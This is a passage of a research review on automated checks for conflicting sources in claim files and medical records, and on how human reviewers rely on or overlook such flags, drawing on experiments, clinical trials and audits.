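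ContraVis lets the reviewer mark a candidate as a true contradiction, a false contradiction, or an exception or refinement. The third choice is useful because the developer can see from it why a flag was unnecessary. But the reviewer can't use any of these choices to record which passage they followed. Zahweh and colleagues offer four options that do record this, though they are designed for cleaning up a collection rather than deciding a claim.

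For the injury claim, the form needs separate fields for whether the conflict is real, which date the reviewer used and what evidence settled it. An auditor could then tell whether the reviewer called the employer or just accepted the AI's date.

An insurer can use reviewers' recorded verdicts to measure how often its flags are right, and Sante and colleagues suggest using them to calibrate the confidence score. But reviewers give these verdicts after reading the model's assessment, and if they tend to agree with it, the score will look better calibrated than it is. Reviewers may also choose "false contradiction" if it is the quickest way to clear a flag. A second reviewer could judge a sample of the flags without seeing the model's assessment or the first verdict.

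### "No conflict found" and "checked, and consistent"

The message "No conflict found" can be true even if the system compared no passages. "Checked, and consistent" should mean that the system compared at least two passages on the same question and judged that they agree. A reviewer may treat the two messages as equivalent, especially if both appear as a green tick.

A blank allergy list in a health record is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked. HL7's *List Empty Reasons*, part of a widely used standard for exchanging health records, has separate codes for why a list is empty. "Nil known" means that a clinician made a reasonable investigation and found nothing to list, and a computer must not assign it by default. Other codes mean that nobody asked, the work has not started or the information is unavailable.

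A conflict check could report each important question in the same way. This is an invented report for the injury claim:

| Question | What the system compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Date of injury | Employer's report and hospital note | Conflict |
| Start of cover | Policy and renewal letter | Checked, and consistent |
| Weekly wage | Payroll record only | Nothing to compare |
| Earlier injuries | Four scanned pages that the system could not read | Not checked |

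For questions that nobody listed in advance, the report can show how much of the file the search covered, for example that the system read 19 of 20 documents and judged 600 of 19,900 possible pairs. These figures should come from the system's log, because a language model could write a plausible but false account of what it compared. They should also count only the text that reached the judge, since a list of uploaded documents would not have revealed the passages that Policy Central lost in its first run.

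The report should also include the check's measured recall. Suppose 10% of files contain one conflict and the check raises no false alarms. If it finds 75% of the conflicts, 2.7% of unflagged files still contain one. If it finds 40%, 6.4% do. Even a file marked "checked, and consistent" may be wrong, because its documents can contain the same mistake.

A display can also show which documents the AI's summary left out. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, arranged documents on a screen by topic or by their relation to the summary. In one example with 60 news articles, the display showed that the summary had largely omitted a group of 26 about science.

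In a test with 18 people, both arrangements raised the average score on ten tasks from 6.3 with a plain list of documents to 8.6. Most of the gain came from judging which topics and documents mattered. Scores for identifying contradicted claims did not clearly improve, perhaps because all the displays, including the plain list, already labeled those claims.

Each claim in the summary gets only one of those labels: supported, contradicted or insufficient evidence. That would not suit the injury claim, where one document supports "13 March" and another contradicts it, so the display needs a label for sources that disagree. A short list of documents the summary doesn't cite would also help, since it would include the employer's report.

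### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on an AI system's output.

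The article doesn't mention source conflicts or require a conflict check. But a reviewer can hardly understand a system's limits if "no conflict found" might mean the system couldn't read half the file. Reporting what the check covered would therefore help a developer meet the requirement.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

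*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, the law does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. For instance, a developer could warn reviewers about automation bias and show every conflict clearly, while an insurer gives them only two minutes per file.

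## Experiments on whether reviewers decide better

The most direct test of a conflict check with experienced reviewers used CLAIRE, a tool Semnani and colleagues built to search Wikipedia for contradictions to the facts in an article. Eight editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies with it than without it. But the study didn't measure whether the editors chose the right fact, which is what matters in a claim. Most of the evidence on decisions comes from experiments in which people answer questions with help from an AI system, and the results depend heavily on whether the AI was right.

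### How CLAIRE searches

CLAIRE works through an article one fact at a time. It is an agent, meaning it reads the results of one search before choosing the next. In the main tests, it could take ten steps, and each search returned 15 passages.

Searching in steps helps when a claim is linked to the contradicting evidence through another page. For example, one Wikipedia article dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. According to a second page, the sentence is on a seal from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third page dates that seal to about 2690 BC, in the 27th century. An agent that has read the second page can search for the tomb next. A single search for the original claim may not find the third page.

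CLAIRE can also look up which person a name refers to. For example, Wikipedia gives 1859 as the birth year of one Jonathan Browning and 1805 for another, but they are son and father, so the dates don't conflict. CLAIRE can also use a language model to explain an unfamiliar term. Finally, it scores how likely the fact is to be inconsistent, from 0 to 1.

CLAIRE's extra searching gave it only a small advantage on a set of labeled facts. Its AUROC for separating inconsistent facts from consistent ones was 0.751, compared with 0.730 for a system that searched once and then judged the results. However, Semnani and colleagues had built the set by discarding facts for which a simple search found no contradiction. That removed most of the conflicts that only an agent would find, so the test probably understates the advantage.

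### Eight editors with 30 minutes per article

The eight editors had each made at least 200 edits, with a median of 2,124. Each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on a different article without it, in random order. CLAIRE ran as a browser extension that highlighted suspect facts and showed an explanation with links to the evidence. In the session without it, editors could use any other tool, including search engines and chatbots, so CLAIRE was compared with strong alternatives. They couldn't do their own searches while using CLAIRE.

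Seven of the eight editors said that CLAIRE made them more confident in identifying inconsistencies. The paper gives no totals, so the 64.7% increase could come from small numbers, such as a rise from 17 conflicts to 28 across all the editors. The paper also doesn't report how many of the recorded inconsistencies were mistaken.

Many of CLAIRE's flags are wrong. In the random sample behind the 3.3% estimate for Wikipedia, only 23 of its 44 flags were right (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 66%). One editor said they felt "very annoyed every time it was wrong". Another noticed that CLAIRE treated Georgian and Palladian architecture as mutually exclusive, so it flagged every American building that the article listed as Palladian in influence but whose own article gave a different style.

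The editors worked on articles from a pool of ten that the researchers had chosen because each contained several inconsistencies. Ordinary articles would contain fewer conflicts but get about as many false flags. The random sample produced 21 false flags in 700 facts, so an article with 200 facts would get about six. There can also be more flags than an editor has time to check. One editor was impressed to see 126 inconsistencies within a few minutes, but checking them all in half an hour would leave about 14 seconds for each.

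The editors in the CLAIRE study only had to look for inconsistencies, whereas a claims reviewer has to decide the claim. In the injury claim, finding both dates would count as a success by the study's measure, even if the reviewer then approved the claim based on the wrong date.

### The nearest thing to a trial of conflict flags

A stronger test would give all reviewers the same files, show the source conflicts to a random half, and compare the final decisions. No published trial appears to have done this with claim files, contracts or policies. The three lawyers who tried ContraVis gave only their opinions.

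The closest substitute for a direct test is a fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reprints the same experiment, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

Each of 208 people saw eight claims with an AI verdict of true or false, and the verdict was wrong for half the claims. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group got explanations that listed the conflicting and agreeing pieces of text behind the AI's uncertainty, another got explanations of the verdict, and the third got no explanation.

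| Group | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts explained | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| Verdict explained | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The differences between groups in how often people used the verdict were small enough to be chance. Whether the verdict was right or wrong made a much bigger difference in every group, probably because people could open the documents with one click. The experiment therefore tested whether an explanation adds anything for people who can already read both documents. A conflict check matters most when the reviewer would not otherwise open the second document.

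The explanations also flagged conflicts poorly. One example concerned the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. One document contained a denial that a professor had said this. The explanation listed that denial as evidence against the claim and a fragment of the same sentence as evidence for it. Some participants found such explanations confusing. A clear statement that two documents give different dates might have worked better, but this experiment can't show that.

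### Evidence without the AI's verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an AI checker's work most help people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models are accurate. For each sentence, the checker had searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about them and given a verdict. Different groups of participants, recruited online, saw different parts of this work.

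The main results cover 280 sentences on which the checker had low confidence and was right 60.5% of the time. When the checker was right, people who saw only its search results and quotes were correct on 79.3% of sentences, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%. Only the first gain was statistically significant, but the evidence did no detectable harm when the checker was wrong.

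Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the checker was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than those without help. These effects roughly canceled out, so the added information helped little overall. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotes may still be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them.

This supports showing the reviewer the text before "13 March, covered", or instead of it, but only if the text includes both the hospital note and the employer's report.

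The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool who had no help judged 82.7% of the full set of sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Showing the search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy. An experienced claims reviewer might likewise gain less from a display that helps a new one.

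### Arguments for and against

When two sources conflict, the reviewer has evidence for two different answers. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested something similar by having ChatGPT argue both for and against a claim. They split 80 people into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge 20 difficult claims. The table shows how often people were right when ChatGPT's ordinary one-sided explanation gave the right answer and when it gave the wrong one.

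| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Compared with the one-sided explanation, arguments for both sides raised accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong but lowered it by 14 when ChatGPT was right. Which display is better overall therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If e is its error rate, showing both sides is better when:

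21 × e > 14 × (1 − e)

This holds when e is above 40%. The same calculation for the passages, where the loss was 8 points and the gain was 19, gives a threshold of about 30%. Both thresholds are rough because the groups were small and the model is now very old.

These results suggest that false flags could make reviewers less accurate. In the earlier example, one flag in six was a real conflict. If the AI followed the wrong document in half of the real conflicts, they would make it wrong in only about 8% of the flagged files. If reviewers behaved like these participants, showing them both sides in every flagged file would lower their accuracy from about 83% to 72%.

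The loss would probably be smaller in document work. ChatGPT had to invent a case for the false side, and sometimes made up facts to do it. For example, it repeated a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins (he ranks fifth), and some people believed it. A conflict check can quote real documents instead. People are also good at dismissing false conflicts when they see two passages side by side, judging by how often the annotators in Mantravadi and colleagues' tests agreed.

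In their written reasons, Si and colleagues' participants most often said that they had gone with whichever argument seemed stronger. This weakness would carry over to claims work, where a reviewer who did the same with the two injury dates would probably choose the doctor's, even though the doctor had only the patient's word for it.

### Contradictions that people saw and ignored

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied what people do when an AI answer contradicts itself. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult two-choice questions each, with prepared AI answers that were wrong half the time. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain a contradiction. For example, one answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for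 Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at roughly half.

People accepted the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. The contradiction helped, but people still accepted the wrong answer most of the time, even in texts of fewer than 180 words. Some may not have noticed the contradiction, and others may have noticed it but trusted the answer anyway.

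The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers didn't assign contradictions at random. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have been easier than the rest. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often one would make people reject a right answer.

Kim and colleagues assigned sources at random. Adding three web links to an answer without an explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. Acceptance of right answers was 67.2% without links and 73.4% with them. Participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. But the people who clicked may have been more careful in general.

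By contrast, 64% of the participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment opened both documents for every claim. The tasks also differed in other ways, but the comparison is a reason to show reviewers the conflicting passages on screen instead of linking to them.

### Two candidate answers

A flag that reads "13 March or 3 March" shows the reviewer two possible answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of display on questions for which GPT-5 mini's confidence was low. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and could choose either or give their own.

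On 122 test questions, participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with it, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. About two thirds of the total gain therefore came from the 38% of questions the model got right.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues also found that people fixated on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. If the same happens with conflict flags, a system that lists the AI's preferred date first will lose some of the benefit of showing the other. Listing the documents in the order they were written would be more neutral, though one would still come first.

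Experienced people may do better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) observed 23 trivia players in teams that each had two AI teammates. Each team gave its own answer, saw the AI answers with explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

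The players also got better at choosing between conflicting answers. When their AI teammates disagreed, they picked the right answer more often as the tournament went on, rising from 27% of cases to 75%. Claims reviewers may not improve in the same way, even with years of experience, because trivia players can find out almost at once whether they were right, while a reviewer may never learn when the worker was really hurt.

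### Reasoning that people can check

In some tasks, an AI explanation helps people catch errors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from a law school entrance exam with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its errors and accepted 62.5% of its right answers. When they also saw an explanation written by the AI, they corrected 47.5% of its errors and accepted 89.2% of its right answers.

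On visual puzzles, people with an AI explanation corrected 16.2% of the errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. The contrast with logic questions may arise because the explanations are harder to check. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. A written account of a visual pattern is much harder to verify.

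Checking the explanation would not help in the injury claim, because its reasoning is sound but it leaves out a key document. This supports using conflict flags, but people missed more than half of the AI's errors even in the best condition of the logic test, where they had all the evidence in front of them.

### From these experiments to claim files

Together, these experiments suggest that showing people the underlying text is safer than showing them a persuasive conclusion. How far that applies to document review depends partly on how often the AI is wrong.

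| Experiment | Participants | AI answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Dahmani and colleagues | Public | 62% |
| Kim and colleagues | Public | 50% |
| Warren and colleagues | Public | 50% |
| Gor and colleagues | Trivia players | 41% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Recruited volunteers | 40% |
| Jain and colleagues | Public | 40% |
| Si and colleagues | Public | 22% |

The experiments may understate over-reliance in ordinary work, because an insurer is unlikely to use a system that is wrong on 40% of its claims. People who see an error every few minutes have a reason to stay alert, while a reviewer who has approved 200 correct summaries in a row may stop checking. However, only a minority of files have a source conflict, and the AI may well be wrong on half of those. A reviewer who knows that could treat flagged files with more suspicion.

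Most participants were members of the public answering questions on unfamiliar subjects. A claims reviewer knows what an employer's report normally contains and which mistakes clerks tend to make, so should be better at judging a conflict than they were. But experience can also lead to habits, such as always believing the hospital. The Wikipedia editors and trivia players had relevant expertise, but they totaled only 31, and neither study randomly assigned people to see or not see conflicts between documents.

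The stakes were low, since participants typically earned a few dollars or pounds and a wrong answer never caused anyone to lose a payment they were entitled to. Reviewers who are accountable for their decisions may take more care, or they may follow the AI because that is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

Time pressure probably makes conflict flags less effective. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people had no time limit and took an average of 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and one minute with ChatGPT's explanation. If reviewers have a daily quota, some will read the summary and skip the passages, which will reduce the advantage of showing them.

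Real claims reviewers have an advantage over the participants in these experiments because they can call the employer. Participants had to work with what was on the screen, and in Warren and colleagues' test the task ended when someone chose to do more research. A flag may be useful mainly because it prompts the reviewer to call, but none of these experiments measured that effect.

A trial with working reviewers would answer more of these questions, and large trials with expert readers are possible. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) randomly assigned reviewers at a machine learning conference to a strict or a permissive policy on using language models, then compared their reviews of 940 papers. The permissive policy had little effect on scores, confidence or quality. The trial didn't test conflict flags, but an insurer could use a similar design to test them.

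The main difficulty would be the number of files needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 70%, a trial would need about 350 decisions on conflicting files in each group, and more if each reviewer handled several. If one file in 20 contained a conflict, each group would need to review about 7,000 files. Planting conflicts would reduce that number, but reviewers would then see conflicts more often than in ordinary work, which might make them more alert.

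### When no flag appears

A conflict check might also make reviewers less careful with the files it doesn't flag. None of these experiments tested this directly, but several results suggest it could.

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people given an explanation were less likely to open all the documents. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to a wrong answer without an explanation raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. They opened a link in 28% of those cases, and 68% of them still gave the wrong answer. Telling reviewers that the system has checked the file could reassure them in the same way.

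Agreement can also reassure people when an answer is wrong. When one AI teammate confirmed a trivia team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both AI teammates gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. A reviewer who sees an AI summary give a date as "13 March", followed by "no conflict found", might take these as two opinions in agreement, even if the check never compared the dates.

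A small test in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) shows how much a reviewer can depend on flags. One reviewer judged the same AI-generated video ads first with AI flags visible and later with them hidden. The AI had flagged seven script lines. The reviewer marked all seven as problems when the flags were visible, but only one when they were hidden. This is weak evidence because it comes from one reviewer and seven lines, and some of the flags may have been wrong. Hiding the flags is also different from running a check that reports nothing.

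If a check makes reviewers less careful, whether it still helps overall depends on how many conflicts it finds. As an invented example, suppose 100 files contain one conflict each, and a careful reviewer would notice 60 of the conflicts without a check. With a check, the reviewer notices 80% of the flags. The table shows how many conflicts the reviewer notices in total.

| Unflagged conflicts that the reviewer notices | Check finds 75% | Check finds 40% |
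|---|---|---|
| 60% (as careful as before) | 75 | 68 |
| 40% | 70 | 56 |
| 20% | 65 | 44 |

The better check helps even if the reviewer becomes much less careful. The weaker one does harm if the reviewer notices fewer than about 47% of the conflicts it doesn't flag. This threshold is lower for reviewers who notice fewer conflicts without a check. In Mantravadi and colleagues' tests, people who read whole documents noticed 43% of the contradictions. For a reviewer like that, the weaker check would do harm only if they noticed fewer than about 18% of the unflagged conflicts. The calculation assumes that unflagged conflicts are as easy to notice as the others, but they may be harder.

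It also leaves out errors that involve no conflict, such as a missing document or a wrong calculation. A reviewer who starts with the flagged conflicts may miss more of these errors.

An insurer could test whether a conflict check makes reviewers less careful by planting conflicts in closed claims and turning off the flags for some of those conflicts. One group would review the claims with the check and another without it. The check would be having this effect if the group using it noticed fewer of the unflagged conflicts than the other group.

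## Evidence from hospitals, benefit offices and asylum decisions

Hospitals routinely compare patients' medicine lists to catch mistakes. In a large trial in Montreal, software that made doctors deal with every difference between the lists halved the share of patients with a discrepancy, but researchers found no fall in injuries from medicines.

### How clinicians compare medicine lists

A patient who enters a hospital may have one medicine list from a family doctor, another from a pharmacy and a third in the hospital's own records. Medication reconciliation means comparing such lists and resolving the differences. *Effectiveness of digital platform in reducing unintentional medication discrepancies* gives the five steps set out by the main US hospital accreditor:

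1. List the medicines the patient takes now.
2. List the medicines to prescribe.
3. Compare the two lists.
4. Decide what to do about each difference.
5. Give the new list to the patient and to the people who care for them.

The first step is to compare sources. In a Jordanian trial reported in *Impacts of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation on discrepancies* (Hammad, Khaled and colleagues, 2025), a pharmacist had 24 hours from admission to build the medication list from at least two sources.

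Clinicians look for unintended differences, such as a heart drug dropped by mistake, rather than intentional ones, such as a blood thinner stopped before surgery. The accreditor's national goal on reconciliation dates from 2005, according to PSNet's *Medication Reconciliation* (2019), a US government-funded guide. In one study, reconciliation at admission took 46 minutes per patient in internal medicine and 92 minutes in geriatrics.

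### Fewer discrepancies but no clear fall in injuries

*Effect of an Electronic Medication Reconciliation Intervention on Adverse Drug Events* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes RightRx, the system tested in the Montreal trial. Using records from Quebec's public insurer, RightRx listed every drug the patient had collected in the past three months alongside those prescribed in the hospital. It grouped drugs of the same class, so a doctor could see aspirin next to warfarin. The doctor had to continue, change or stop every drug before finalizing the discharge prescription, and had to choose a reason for any change to a drug the patient took at home.

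The researchers randomly assigned two hospital units to use RightRx and two to carry on as usual. The table shows the results for 3,491 patients.

| Outcome | RightRx | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended discrepancy | 26.4% | 56.0% |
| Drug left out | 7.9% | 42.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 2.4% | 10.1% |
| Unintended dose change | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Injury from a medicine within 30 days | 4.6% | 4.0% |
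| Emergency visit within 30 days | 26.2% | 26.6% |

The differences in dose changes, injuries and emergency visits could all be chance.

Better paperwork may explain part of the fall in discrepancies. The researchers counted a missing drug as a mistake unless the medical record showed that someone had stopped it. RightRx made doctors record their reasons, but usual care did not, so a sensible decision to stop a drug could go unrecorded and be counted as a mistake only in the usual-care units. An insurer could make the same error if it judged a conflict check by how many conflicts reviewers marked as resolved.

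The injury result is not conclusive, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds of injury ran from 67% lower with RightRx to 48% higher. Tamblyn and colleagues calculated that their trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of 2.5 percentage points in injury rates. RightRx prevented discrepancies for about 30 in every 100 patients, so to produce a difference that large, it would also have had to prevent an injury for about one in 12 of those patients. If the true figure were one in 50, injuries would have fallen by only 0.6 percentage points, and the trial would probably not have detected the difference.

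Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that many discrepancies are harmless and that pharmacists or family doctors may have corrected others in time. Patients' odds of injury did not rise significantly with the number of discrepancies, but they rose by 9% with each new drug. The new drugs were mostly prescribed deliberately, and comparing medication lists can't show that a deliberate prescription will do harm.

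Cochrane's *What interventions improve the accuracy and continuity of medication lists*, a 2018 review of 25 randomised trials, found a similar pattern. A risk ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with reconciliation.

| Outcome | Trials | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one discrepancy | 20 | 0.53 (0.42–0.67) | Very low |
| Preventable injury from a medicine | 3 | 0.37 (0.09–1.57) | Very low |
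| Any injury from a medicine | 4 | 1.09 (0.91–1.30) | Low |
| Unplanned return to hospital | 5 | 0.72 (0.44–1.18) | Moderate |

Even the fall in discrepancies is uncertain, because the reviewers had little confidence in the trials behind it. *The impact of pharmacists-led medicines reconciliation on healthcare outcomes in secondary care* (Cheema, Alhomoud and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 randomised trials and found a 42% fall in discrepancies and a borderline 22% fall in the use of health care. The two reviews came out in the same year and probably share many trials, so the second adds less evidence than it seems to. *Evaluation of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation at county hospitals in China*, a later non-randomised comparison, also found fewer discrepancies but no significant difference in readmissions.

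Some evidence suggests that patients benefit. *Impact of pharmacist-supported transition of care services* pooled two trials with 801 patients and found 66% lower odds of a preventable injury. But the patients knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, and the size of the effect differed considerably between the trials. Tamblyn and colleagues note that the only programs shown to reduce injuries also had a pharmacist review the patient's medicines and follow up after discharge. This fits the idea that the benefit comes from acting on discrepancies, though a pharmacist who phones patients may also catch problems unrelated to the lists.

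### Language models and patient records

Language models can now do some of this comparison. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could check doctors' and nurses' notes against the tables in the same patient's electronic record. This often takes interpretation, because a note may describe a patient's condition while the tables hold only the measurements.

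People first checked 8,042 items from 105 notes and labeled 27% of them inconsistent with the tables. The rate was 42% in discharge summaries and 16% in the other notes. These figures overstate how often the records contradict each other, because an item also counted as inconsistent if the tables had no entry to support it.

The researchers' system works in four steps:

1. It splits the note by topic and turns phrases such as "Postoperative Day 3" into dates.
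2. It picks out the items that ought to have a matching entry in the tables.
3. It drops past illnesses and future plans, since the tables cover only the current hospital stay.
4. It searches the tables for each remaining item and labels the item consistent or inconsistent.

The third step removes a common kind of near miss. Without it, the share of the system's results that were correct fell from 72% to 63%, although the system handled slightly more items correctly overall. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, the full system correctly identified and labeled 73% to 80% of the items, depending on the type of note. Those figures include consistent items, so they don't show what share of the contradictions the system found. With all four models Kwon and colleagues tried, the most common mistake was stopping the search too early.

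When a note and a table disagree, the table may be wrong. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports a test on cancer patients' records in which about 7.5% of the routinely collected data did not match the values found on manual review. A table can also be out of date. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026) points out that clinic notes often record that a patient has started, stopped or paused a drug when the structured medication history for the same visit doesn't. Even when the note and the table agree, the patient may not be taking the drug.

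AI can also introduce new errors into a record. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes by three AI scribes, which write up a consultation from a recording. One note wrongly attributed the grandmother's breast cancer to the patient's mother, contradicting the note's own history section. Another recorded a heart test as done when the clinician had only tried to arrange one. A conflict check could catch the first error from the note alone, but it would need the transcript to catch the second.

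Omissions are even harder to catch. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) had five open models extract medicine lists from the records of 200 invented patients, and the models left drugs out more often than they made them up. If a model prepares both the medicine list and the summary, a drug missing from the list may never reach the check. But a specialized model can find omissions when it is given the right evidence. The X-ray checker in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* caught 97.4% of omissions and 98.0% of contradictions.

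### Medication alerts and why doctors override them

Prescribing software also compares each new prescription with the patient's recorded allergies, other drugs and test results, and alerts the doctor to problems. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of how doctors respond to these alerts. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of them, depending on the study.

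| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The ranges in the last column are wide partly because each study used its own criteria for an appropriate override. Poly and colleagues suggest cutting back the alerts that doctors usually have good reason to override, such as those about allergies and duplicate drugs.

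A high override rate can mean that doctors are ignoring good advice or that the advice is bad. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who responded perfectly would have overridden about 93% of them. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so the share of relevant alerts was probably higher among all alerts.

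Doctors also override alerts they should heed, including alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78% of 4,120 alerts, and reviewers considered only 29% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. The 40 prescribers who received more than 20 alerts each overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70% on average. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, which may explain the difference. But the 40 may also have had patients for whom the alerts were less useful.

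*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts, most often giving the reason "Will Monitor as Recommended". Choosing that from a menu takes a second and doesn't show that anyone monitored the patient. "Checked with employer" on a claim form would have the same weakness unless the reviewer also had to enter whom they spoke to and when.

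Clinicians accept some alerts much more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings that a patient's genes could make certain painkillers riskier. Clinicians accepted 63% of the 2,361 alerts. They accepted 96% when the patient had not taken such a painkiller before, but only 40% when the patient had. An earlier prescription may have reassured them, sometimes with good reason. Claims reviewers could be similarly reluctant to act on a conflict that a colleague had already let pass.

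*Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* cites evidence that tools work when they recommend an action at the moment of the decision. A conflict check could, for example, recommend calling the employer to confirm the date.

RightRx went further by producing a prescription only after the doctor had dealt with every drug. Staff reconciled medicines for 96% of patients in internal medicine, up from 83%, and for 81% in surgery, up from under 1%. An insurer could likewise block approval of a claim until the reviewer had chosen an injury date and recorded the evidence for it. To limit alert fatigue, it should do this only when the conflict could change the decision.

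### Insight and US disability hearings

People who disagree with a decision on US Social Security disability benefits can ask for a hearing before a judge and then appeal the judge's decision. Social Security's appeals staff developed Insight, software that flags possible contradictions and policy breaches in the text of hearing decisions. In an invented example, a decision finds that a claimant can't stand for more than two hours a day, then concludes that they could work as a security guard who stands all day.

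Insight is therefore only a partial model for a conflict check. It mainly checks whether a decision contradicts itself or the rules, and a consistent decision can still fail to account for a medical record that contradicts it.

The most detailed evidence comes from a 2019 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies*. It describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases in the first five months after all appeals analysts got access to the Insight software.

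| | With Insight | Without Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that analysts recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases sent back to the analyst for quality problems | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Cases also took an average of 4.7 fewer days with Insight.

Nobody randomly assigned the analysts or the cases. Analysts chose when to use Insight, and used it 55% to 60% of the time. The more careful analysts may have used it more, or analysts may have skipped it on awkward cases. Insight also didn't work on dismissals or partly favorable decisions, so if the study included those, the cases reviewed with and without it were of different kinds. The extra recorded errors could be real ones that other analysts missed, or incorrect flags that analysts accepted. A second internal study found that more than 86% of flags were right, which supports the first explanation, but it covered only two types of flag.

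The agency also gave Insight to the staff who draft decisions for judges, and required them to use it when a decision was fully favorable to the claimant. It hoped that fewer cases would come back from appeal. By the time of the audit, the agency had spent over $3.4 million on the software but hadn't compared decisions written with and without it, so the auditors could not tell whether it had this effect.

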